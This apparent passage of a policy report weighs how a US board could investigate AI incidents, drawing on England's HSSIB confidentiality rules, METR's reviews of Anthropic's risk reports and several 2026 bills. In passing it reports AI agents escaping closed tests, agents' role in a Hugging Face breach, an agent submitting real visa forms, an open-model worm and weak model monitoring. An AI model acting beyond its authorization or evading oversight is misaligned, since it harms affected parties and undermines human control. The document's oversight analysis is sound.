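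The visa forms and the tip probably fail the Australian test only because that law is limited to cyber security incidents. An AI board would do better to use Australia's criteria but apply them to a wider range of events.

The Hugging Face breach clearly deserved a full investigation. Neither of the other two incidents did on its own, but together they would justify a short inquiry into how developers test agents on live websites. The board could ask several companies whether their agents can submit real forms, who checks the logs and how soon. If the answers were similar, it could recommend that developers use copies of websites for these tests. Anthropic cannot answer those questions for its competitors, and the agencies that received the forms have little reason to ask them.

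### Open models and ordinary deployments

All three events involved a frontier developer that held records it could look back through. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is too narrow a basis for a reporting system. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer may never see what it does. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face breach.

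Matias and Zhang also point to the growth of ordinary agents. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business. In September Meta released Muse, an agent system that quickly passed four million users. New York's law defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Those measures are a poor guide to what a cheap agent can do with access to a bank account. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They would also collect reports from the whole supply chain, not only the company that trained the model.

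There is a good case for giving a board the same breadth. A model that gives bad advice in a thousand clinics could do more harm than a dramatic escape from a laboratory, and the clinics may hold the only evidence. But such cases would be far more numerous than incidents at frontier developers, so the objection that the board would be swamped is stronger here. Anthropic's search does not measure how many serious failures occur among millions of users of other companies' agents.

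Incidents involving downloaded models would also be harder to investigate, because there may be no logs and the person who ran the model may be impossible to identify. Matias and Zhang note that there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so reports from a hospital and a software company might not be comparable.

A board could still include open models and ordinary deployments in its mandate while being selective about the cases it takes. It could look for the same failure across many deployments, then investigate a few well-documented examples in depth. If the board took only frontier cases year after year, its published refusals would show what it was passing over.

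## Confidential evidence: England's health investigators and METR's review of Anthropic

An AI review board would collect evidence that it could not publish, such as an engineer's account of a mistake or the details of how a company trained its model. England's health investigators work under a law that keeps their confidential evidence from almost everyone. No such law covers METR, which reviews Anthropic's safety claims. Its staff read the company's internal evidence by agreement, and Anthropic decides which confidential parts they may publish.

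### What HSSIB must keep secret

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates failures that put patients in England at risk, to learn from them rather than assign blame. It can compel clinicians to cooperate, but the law forbids it to disclose the evidence they give, an arrangement known as the "safe space". MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published by an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, calls this essential for doctors to take part without fear.

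The *Health and Care Act 2022* set the rules, which took effect on 1 October 2023. It defines protected material as any information, document, equipment or other item that HSSIB holds for its investigations, that relates to a "qualifying incident" and that nobody has lawfully made public. A qualifying incident is one that has or may have implications for patient safety, so near misses count. The protection applies even if HSSIB decides not to investigate the incident.

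Nobody outside HSSIB may receive protected material unless an exception applies. This rule covers patients, families, employers, the police, professional regulators and coroners. Most officials cannot use their own legal powers to demand or seize the material from HSSIB, though the Act does not affect powers that the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures could have created. The ban still applies to staff after they leave HSSIB. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks it can be fined, and so can an outsider who receives a draft report and passes on protected material from it without a reasonable excuse.

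The ban covers only what HSSIB holds. The police or a patient's lawyer can still seek the original records from the hospital.

Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* contains the main exceptions. HSSIB may share whatever an investigation requires, for example by sending out a draft for comment. It may give evidence to prosecutors only for offences against the safe space or the investigation itself. It may also warn someone who can deal with "a serious and continuing risk" to patients or the public, but must disclose no more than necessary. An AI board would need this last exception so that it could tell developers about an unfixed weakness several of them shared before it published its final report.

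Anyone may also ask the High Court to order disclosure, and HSSIB may argue against it. The judge can order it only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm of discouraging people from giving information to current and future investigations and of hindering improvements in the safety of care. A minister can add exceptions by regulation for particular kinds of material or purposes, but not for a particular incident, so no minister can single out one politically useful case and expose its witnesses.

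HSSIB must publish a report at the end of each investigation. The report can draw on protected material, and it gives the public the investigators' conclusions and recommendations but not the interview transcripts. HSSIB must also publish guidance on when and how it might disclose protected material to outsiders. Its *Sharing information* explains the exceptions to this protection, for people who may be deciding whether to talk to HSSIB.

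### Do protected witnesses say more?

The argument for the safe space is that clinicians who fear a lawsuit or the loss of their licence will leave out the details that explain an error. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space* reports that HSSIB also thinks the safe space gives staff more freedom to raise concerns not directly connected to the incident. A nurse asked about one wrong dose might mention that the ward is short of staff every weekend.

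The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Much of it rests on a comparison with air accident investigation, which has similar rules, and on what clinicians' representatives expect. HSSIB's predecessor, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), had no such statute and still persuaded staff to give interviews.

In 2023, a claimant suing over an injury after a birth wanted HSIB's interviews with midwives, and the court ordered their disclosure. Fieldfisher's *Landmark court order requires HSSIB to disclose confidential interviews* reports that the judge set a very strict test for disclosure, allowing claimants to obtain only material central to a dispute. But the judge did not think clinicians had ever had blanket confidentiality, because a court could always have ordered disclosure. The law firm Clyde & Co (2023) was concerned that the court rejected the argument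 that its order could compromise the safe space.

The ruling doesn't cover HSSIB's evidence under the 2022 Act, but it does cover the maternity investigators who took over HSIB's work on births and now sit within the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. England therefore has two groups of investigators interviewing clinicians, and HSSIB's has much stronger protection. Comparing what staff tell each group would provide better evidence than either side has now, although births differ from other kinds of care. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. HSIB's experience shows that staff will talk without a firm guarantee, but not what they left out.

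Patients and families object that the secrecy applies to them too. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor describes representing a woman who asked HSIB for documents under data protection law shortly before the Act passed. The solicitor thought the woman had an arguable right to see them before the Act, but that the Act had since cast "a cloak of secrecy" over the investigators' work. English hospitals have a separate duty of candour to tell patients when care has gone seriously wrong, but patients then depend on the hospital's account. Patients can apply to the High Court, but this is slow and expensive for someone who only wants to know what happened.

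The government first planned to give coroners access. The MDU campaigned against this, and the Act's exceptions do not include coroners. A coroner can still call the same witnesses, who may be less frank the second time.

The case for secrecy is strong for interviews, because fear of blame can stop a nurse from talking. It is much weaker for other evidence, such as a device's log, which is recorded whether or not anyone fears blame. The Act nevertheless gives both the same initial protection and leaves the High Court to distinguish between them. An AI board's statute could instead protect what engineers say and allow logs to be withheld only where they contain trade secrets, private data or information useful to an attacker. People harmed by an AI system could then see much of the factual record without learning which engineer had explained it.

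### HSSIB's future and its work on AI

HSSIB may not stay independent. In July 2025 Penny Dash, who had reviewed patient safety bodies for the government, recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission. Witnesses would then have to trust an internal barrier to keep their evidence confidential within an organisation that can prosecute their employer. In September 2026 HSSIB was still issuing statements under its own name, with Rosie Benneyworth as interim chief executive.

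One of those statements, published on 10 September, concerned AI. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) gave Benneyworth's reaction to a report by a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. She agreed that patients and staff needed clear information about how AI was being used and easy ways to raise concerns. She also said HSSIB had recently opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, which listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. She said the technology's implications for patient safety were "not fully understood".

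That investigation could test how the safe space works for AI evidence. If a supplier gives HSSIB its error records for a case in which the software wrote down the wrong dose, the records HSSIB holds become protected material, like the doctor's interview. HSSIB would then have to decide how much of the supplier's technical evidence other hospitals need to see.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's Risk Reports set out how likely it thinks its models are to cause catastrophic harm. It published a redacted version of the August 2026 report and gave METR a private version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR, using only the private version.

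Under the terms of this review, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication, but it did neither. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the review. It also said that Anthropic's comments had led to small changes in wording and some improvements in method, but had not changed any conclusion.

The internal report contained examples, left out of the public version, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But leaving out the examples, whatever Anthropic's reasons, would have given anyone who read only the public report too favourable a view of the monitoring.

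METR's disclosure partly corrected this. Readers learned that the missing material counted against Anthropic, though they could not judge for themselves how much.

### When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced closer access for METR under different terms. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would instead let outside evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received office space, company hardware and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analysis.

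Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and in November it did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

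METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could veto, but it removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more confidential data.

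There is little sign that Anthropic used redactions to suppress criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, said that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed both criticisms to appear, though the public had little means of checking METR's conclusions.

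Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had argued in September against relying on such private judgements. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot just check a company's claim against a standard. Other researchers need the evidence to develop those standards. METR's experience supports this argument, since it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The argument applies fully to an incident board's judgement of whether the same thing will happen again, but less strongly to its account of what happened, because the board can often establish from logs when an agent left a closed test.

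The redactions also kept the evidence from Parliament. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but did not accept that it justified withholding them from a committee that could read them in private.

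Byrne had the better argument. Anthropic said it was concerned that competitors would benefit, but giving a committee a confidential copy would create much less of that risk than publication, though committees do leak. An American board would need rules for obtaining confidential evidence in advance, so that its access did not depend on a company agreeing to a written request.

### Publishing findings and protecting testimony

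HSSIB's example suggests that an AI board should publish its findings and reasons but keep interview transcripts secret. The reasons matter because, without them, METR's readers could have learned that the risk was low but not that this depended on the models' limited abilities.

Existing American law would protect the transcripts only in part. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements to its crash investigators under the exemption for internal government documents. But those witnesses worked for the Air Force, and in 2001 the Court refused to treat documents as internal when they came from outsiders pursuing their own interests. An OpenAI engineer's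 interview might therefore not qualify. The exemption for confidential business information could cover the engineer's description of a training method, but it less clearly covers an admission that a manager ignored a warning.

Congress should therefore explicitly exempt testimony to the board from FOIA. Since 2009, a new law creating such an exemption has had to cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA to take effect.

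The exemption would not be enough, because FOIA governs public requests, not lawsuits. A plaintiff could still ask a court to order the board to hand over the transcripts, and the NTSB's bar on using its reports in civil suits would not cover transcripts. The statute would need a second clause that keeps testimony out of court unless a judge orders its disclosure under a test like the High Court's. A complete ban would be risky in criminal cases, where a defendant may have a constitutional right to evidence that points to innocence. The judge could read the transcript privately before deciding.

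### Letting the board decide on redactions

The board, rather than the company, should decide what to remove from a report. A company knows best which details are secret, but it also benefits from hiding embarrassing ones, and readers can't tell which motive prompted a redaction.

American law would give companies more control than this, unless Congress changed it for the board. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that such information counted as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information qualifies if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Frontier developers keep nearly all their technical information private, so they could have most of their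 evidence treated as confidential.

The board could not legally release some of this material without authorisation from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless another law authorises them to. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency could not use its own regulations to authorise disclosure without a basis in statute. Congress would need to include that authority in the law governing the board, as it did for the NTSB, which may publish trade secrets to protect health and safety.

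Companies should still have a chance to object. A 1987 executive order already requires agencies to notify a business before releasing its confidential information and to consider its objections. The business can then sue. An AI board could follow this procedure with short deadlines and publish the undisputed parts of a report while a court considers the rest.

The Constitution imposes a further limit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. Monsanto had a much weaker claim over data it submitted after the law gave notice that disclosure was possible. The board should therefore never promise complete secrecy, and its statute should state in advance what it may publish. This might not be enough for subpoenaed evidence, because a developer must hand it over,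 whereas Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. The board would be wise to publish a trade secret only when other developers or the public need it to avoid serious harm. It can usually explain that a company ignored an alarm, for example, without publishing the company's training methods.

### Describing what is missing

METR's practice of describing redactions would fit easily into American law. FOIA already requires agencies to show how much they have deleted and which exemption they relied on, unless doing so would reveal protected information. If a requester sues, the agency normally has to list the documents it has withheld and justify withholding each one.

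But an exemption number gives readers little information. "Confidential commercial information" could mean a price list or 20 examples of a safeguard failing. The board should describe what kind of material it removed and state which findings depend on it. It should also disclose whether the material makes the company look better or worse, as METR did in October.

The board will be unable to describe some redactions safely, and someone outside it should check those. Australia's protected report need not be given to Parliament. In the United States, FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask the board for the full report without having to persuade the company. The law creating the board should confirm that the committee can see technical evidence, and should set penalties for leaks. The committee's version should omit witnesses' names,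 or engineers will expect their interviews to reach the press.

### Delaying details that would help attackers

Some technical details are dangerous only for a time. If the board explains how an agent broke out of a closed test, it could help someone repeat the attack while other developers still use the same software. Once those developers have fixed the flaw, the same explanation would help engineers avoid similar ones.

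FOIA has no general exemption for information that would be useful to an attacker. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about its explosives stores, even though their release might be dangerous. The government can classify some information on national security grounds, but ordinary software flaws often won't qualify. The exemption for law enforcement records might not help a board that doesn't enforce the law. FOIA would give some protection to companies' confidential information, but possibly none to the board's analysis of an attack.

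The statute should therefore let the board withhold such details temporarily. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The board could start with the same period and publish sooner if everyone affected has fixed the flaw. It should have to give a written reason for extending the delay.

Long extensions would sometimes be justified. Patching a company's servers does not change the copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a method of removing its safeguards may work for as long as they use those copies. In such a case the board could immediately publish the cause and its recommendations but withhold the exact method. It could also use an exception like HSSIB's to warn the developers and hosting companies that can reduce the danger.

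## The 2026 bills: a new board or existing agencies

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed two bills that would create a federal board to investigate AI incidents. Other bills would give parts of the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department or private auditors. None of the bills had become law by early December. The White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have begun to collect evidence under their existing powers.

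### Senator Markey's board of investigations

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced his bill on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations much like the NTSB. The President would appoint five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, with no more than three from one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would work separately from regulators and could not assign legal fault or liability.

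The board's mandate is narrower than its name suggests. It would mainly review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, gaps in federal oversight, and near misses in which someone "narrowly averted" an unauthorised hack. It would not review a case in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

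Even the Hugging Face breach, which helped prompt the bill, is not clearly covered by it. Hugging Face is a private company, and the usual federal definition of critical infrastructure covers only systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. The board could argue that Hugging Face is part of the AI supply chain because developers everywhere download models from it, and that would probably justify a general study. But a company could still challenge a subpoena in court on this point, which could take months. Congress could avoid the dispute by covering any serious break-in by an AI agent, whoever the victim is.

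It is also doubtful that the incident with Anthropic's visa forms would count, because the model reached a federal website but did not hack it. The wording on near misses seems to cover only attacks that somebody stopped, so an agent that escaped from a test, looked around the internet and gave up might not count either, although its developer would have just as much to learn.

The board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, which could be a problem because the Commerce Department contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models in cooperation with their developers. If CAISI had tested a model and missed the behaviour that later caused an incident, the board would have to examine part of the department it was coordinating with. This would be tolerable if they only exchanged information, but much less so if the board had to ask for the Secretary's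 approval.

Johnson mentions no budget, no criteria for choosing cases, no duty on companies to report incidents to the board, no requirement that members serve full time and no protection for testimony. The ban on assigning fault would not by itself stop an engineer's interview from being used in court. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can probably also dismiss members at will before their five-year terms end.

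### One board for cyber and AI incidents

The other bill is bipartisan and would create a single review board for cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta links it to a series of technology outages, and reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Outages often have no attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A board that could investigate such failures would have a wider mandate than Markey's.

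There are good reasons for one board to review both cyber and AI incidents. The Hugging Face breach was both, and two separate boards might have spent the first week deciding which of them should investigate. Much of the work of tracing an intruder is the same whether the intruder is a person or a model. A combined board would also have enough cases to keep its specialists busy.

The board might give AI too little attention, because cyber incidents are far more common and could fill a small board's calendar. Its staff might also keep to familiar questions and treat a model's misbehaviour as a security problem, as OpenAI first did in July. Congress could reduce these risks by reserving some seats and staff positions for people who know how developers train and test models.

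This bill is the more politically promising of the two because it has bipartisan support. Its board's chances of doing better than the CSRB depend mainly on whether it would have full-time members, the freedom to choose its cases and the power to issue subpoenas.

### Reports and shutdown orders at Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its models' role in the breach. The bill would require developers to build a way to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

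According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), DHS would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could match its response to the threat. It could make a company throttle a model's abilities, limit who uses it, suspend it or shut it down completely. The bill would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

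A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so even the lower fine could exceed that.

Two less prominent provisions would be more useful to an investigator than the kill switch. Companies would have to tell DHS about some kinds of incident and keep the technical evidence, such as the model's weights and its telemetry (data a system automatically records about its own operation). If the law also gave investigators access to a preserved model, they could rerun it, which METR and Redwood Research were unable to do.

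Lieu's office does not specify when the duty to preserve records begins. If it began only when a company had to report an incident, it would have come too late for some of OpenAI's records from May. The revenue test could also cause trouble, because OpenAI might argue that it earned nothing from the research model that carried out most of the July attack, which was never meant for release. The bill should count a company's total revenue from AI and then cover every large model the company runs, released or not.

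DHS is a questionable place to keep this evidence. The department dismissed every member of the CSRB during an inquiry. Nextgov/FCW reported that in October 2026 a hacktivist group claimed to have obtained DHS records, and that the leak exposed staff members' contact details and sensitive job information. A company asked to report an unfixed weakness to the department would reasonably want to know who else might read the report.

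The government already has one blunt way to restrict a model. According to Lieu, the Commerce Department used its export-control authority to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Officials who rely on export law have to fit each emergency to its terms, which is an argument for a power designed for restricting AI models. But other developers wouldn't learn what went wrong from the use of either power.

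### Audits and voluntary reports at the Commerce Department

Other lawmakers prefer to build on CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The most ambitious plan is *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft would create no new agency. It would give CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year to set standards and oversee licensed private auditors, who would examine models after training. No federal agency could veto a release.

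*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have an auditor check whether a frontier developer has complied with the Act and whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring are adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also have CISA award grants to American developers of critical open-source software, and would require AI companies to give those developers access to models that can find and fix flaws.

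Audits could prevent some incidents, but they are a poor way to explain one. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June might have correctly confirmed that a monitoring tool was running and that staff were on call to answer its alerts. An investigator would ask why those staff advised letting a test continue after the alert of 27 June. An auditor who had approved the company's procedures would also be badly placed to judge them after they failed, as would CAISI, which would oversee the auditors.

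Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as a bill. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A LessWrong commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, discusses the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits and transparency with a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public could report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for leaving out the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act draft. An engineer could therefore tell the government about an incident that an employer had kept quiet, but the bill would not protect the engineer if the employer found out.

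The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary names those of California, New York and Illinois. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but a future board would depend on whatever reporting remained. Congress should therefore keep the state reporting duties until a federal one is working.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The board would work out how to test which abilities make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and would write best practices on topics such as cyber security and the risk from a developer's own staff. Its listed duties do not include investigating incidents.

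Warner's membership rules for the Risk Board address problems that an investigating board would also face. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some with ties to AI developers and some without. All members would need top secret clearances and would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment relationships. They would also have to recuse themselves from decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. This recusal rule has a gap, because a member from one frontier developer might gain nothing direct from a harsh finding about another and so could still take part in the decision.

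The procedure for vacancies is more original. When a member left early, the chair would nominate a successor from the same category and the remaining members would vote. An administration could not leave the board short of members by declining to fill individual seats, as it can with the NTSB. The procedure would fail if someone dismissed all the members at once, because nobody would be left to vote.

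A separate part of Warner's bill would require NIST to set up a voluntary incident reporting system and a public database within a year. The bill defines an incident as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so near misses qualify. NIST would link reports of the same incident under one identifier, which would help when a single model does a little harm in many places. It would give priority to systems in critical infrastructure, incidents with severe effects and widely used products.

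NIST would also have to identify the causes of each incident, including whether they lay in the system, its deployment or its use. This is the closest the bill comes to an investigation, but NIST would have to rely on public reports and whatever companies chose to send. It would also have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The New York hospital figures, in which the compulsory system logged far more events than the voluntary one, suggest that many incidents would never reach the database.

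Warner's confidentiality clause is a better model. It exempts the reports from public records requests and cites the paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act that such laws must cite. Sending a report would not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. The clause does not cover testimony, because nobody would testify under the bill.

Two smaller bills, both sponsored by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would also send reports to existing departments. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Kill Switch Act would send reports to DHS. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a company could have to report the same breach separately to each department.

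H.R. 9333, introduced on 18 June, would set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws through NIST, with a national database but apparently no penalties, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* (2026). The House science committee included the bill in a session for amending and voting on bills, according to the full title of Babin's *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

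The table compares Markey's board with the three main alternatives.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main source of information | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill | A new five-member board | Subpoenas | It could compel evidence but not assign fault. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | Compulsory incident reports and preserved records | DHS could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance. |
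| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and licensed private auditors | Audits after training | No agency could veto a release. |
| Warner's bill | NIST, with the NSA testing models | Voluntary incident reports, and access to models at least 21 days before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day would back up the NSA's access, but nothing would compel an incident report. |

### What the White House and the FTC already do

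The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* calls it the Task Force for Super Intelligence and identifies its chair as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats.

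The process is fast, and a company that wants government contracts may comply without the threat of a fine. Intelligence officials can also check whether a foreign government was involved. But they are used to keeping what they learn secret, so they might not share a report made to the force. Like the CSRB, the process was not created by statute, so a president could end it as quickly.

The administration's record on a related matter, its process for reviewing frontier models, is not encouraging. In the summer of 2026 it shared an outline of the process with a handful of technology companies but did not publish the specifics. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document, LaCasse reported in September in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through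 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The FTC can compel evidence. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

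These subpoenas weaken the claim that nobody in Washington has the power to investigate. They also reach several companies at once, unlike a voluntary inquiry at one developer. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. If OpenAI had described its safeguards accurately and they had failed anyway, the agency might find nothing to act on and close the case without telling anyone why the safeguards failed.

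The FTC has another tool that comes closer to a board's work. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything, and it can publish what it finds, apart from trade secrets. In January 2024 it used this power to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study of how AI agents are tested would be useful and would not require new legislation. But the FTC can sue over misconduct it discovers, and it has little experience of reconstructing what an AI agent did.

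### Should the investigator be able to give orders?

The Kill Switch Act would bring reports, evidence and shutdown orders together in one department. The 2025 paper *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* goes further. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough to release. The developer would then have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would investigate and could make every relevant developer improve its security.

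An agency with these powers would not have to spend two decades urging a regulator to act, as the NTSB did over ADS-B In. If a weakness were discovered at OpenAI, the agency could also require competitors to fix it, including any that had read the report and done nothing.

If such an agency had learned of the July breach on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it could have ordered OpenAI that day to stop running cyber tests on systems with any route to the internet. It could also have told other developers to check their systems. The power to give orders is plainly better for containment, since a board could only have asked the companies to take these steps.

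For longer-term repairs, however, an agency that acted on OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive would have ordered developers to store test solutions more securely. When Wijk and colleagues corrected that account five weeks later, the agency would have had to admit that it had fixed the wrong thing. Officials do sometimes admit such mistakes, but an investigator that had not issued an order would find it easier.

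That difficulty grows with the agency's responsibilities. Under the 2025 proposal, the agency would help change developers' safety procedures after each incident. When the next incident occurred under those procedures, the agency would be investigating its own advice. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation for this reason. It stated in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 that the board would have to criticise other agencies and could do so properly only if it was totally independent of them.

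Witnesses would probably also be more guarded with an interviewer who could order a shutdown. The evidence for this from English health investigations is weak, but a frontier developer would have more to lose than most hospitals, since one candid answer could lead to its main product being taken off the market.

Job security is no longer much of a reason to separate investigation from enforcement, since the President can probably dismiss investigators whether or not they also enforce rules.

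On balance, the roles should still be separate but linked. The NTSB showed how this can work after the 2025 collision near Washington. It took a year to establish the probable cause, but within six weeks it had issued an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters off part of the route when planes were using certain runways. The Transportation Secretary, who had the power to close the route, adopted the recommendation the same day, so the investigators did not need that power themselves.

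The Kill Switch Act could give an AI board a similar partner in DHS, which could hold the emergency power. The board could send DHS an urgent warning as soon as the evidence justified one. Within a few days, DHS would have to act or publish its reasons for declining. The board could include logs and technical findings with the warning, but not interview transcripts. Shutdown orders would not cover slower repairs, such as removing impossible tasks from tests, so the board would have to rely on persuasion for those until Congress gave an agency the authority to set standards.

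### The objections to a new board

Senator Hassan asked in 2024 what the CSRB added when others were already investigating, and critics can fairly ask the same about an AI board. METR, Redwood Research, Alabama's attorney general, the FTC, the EU's AI Office and the Australian government have all been investigating OpenAI's conduct in 2026. But each had its own purpose and limits, and possibly none of them will examine why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

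A board would not spare companies much paperwork, though. If the law protects testimony by barring regulators from using what witnesses tell the board, regulators will have to collect their own evidence, and the company will answer some questions twice. Congress could reduce this duplication by letting everyone use the board's factual findings and deciding in advance who examines the original machines first.

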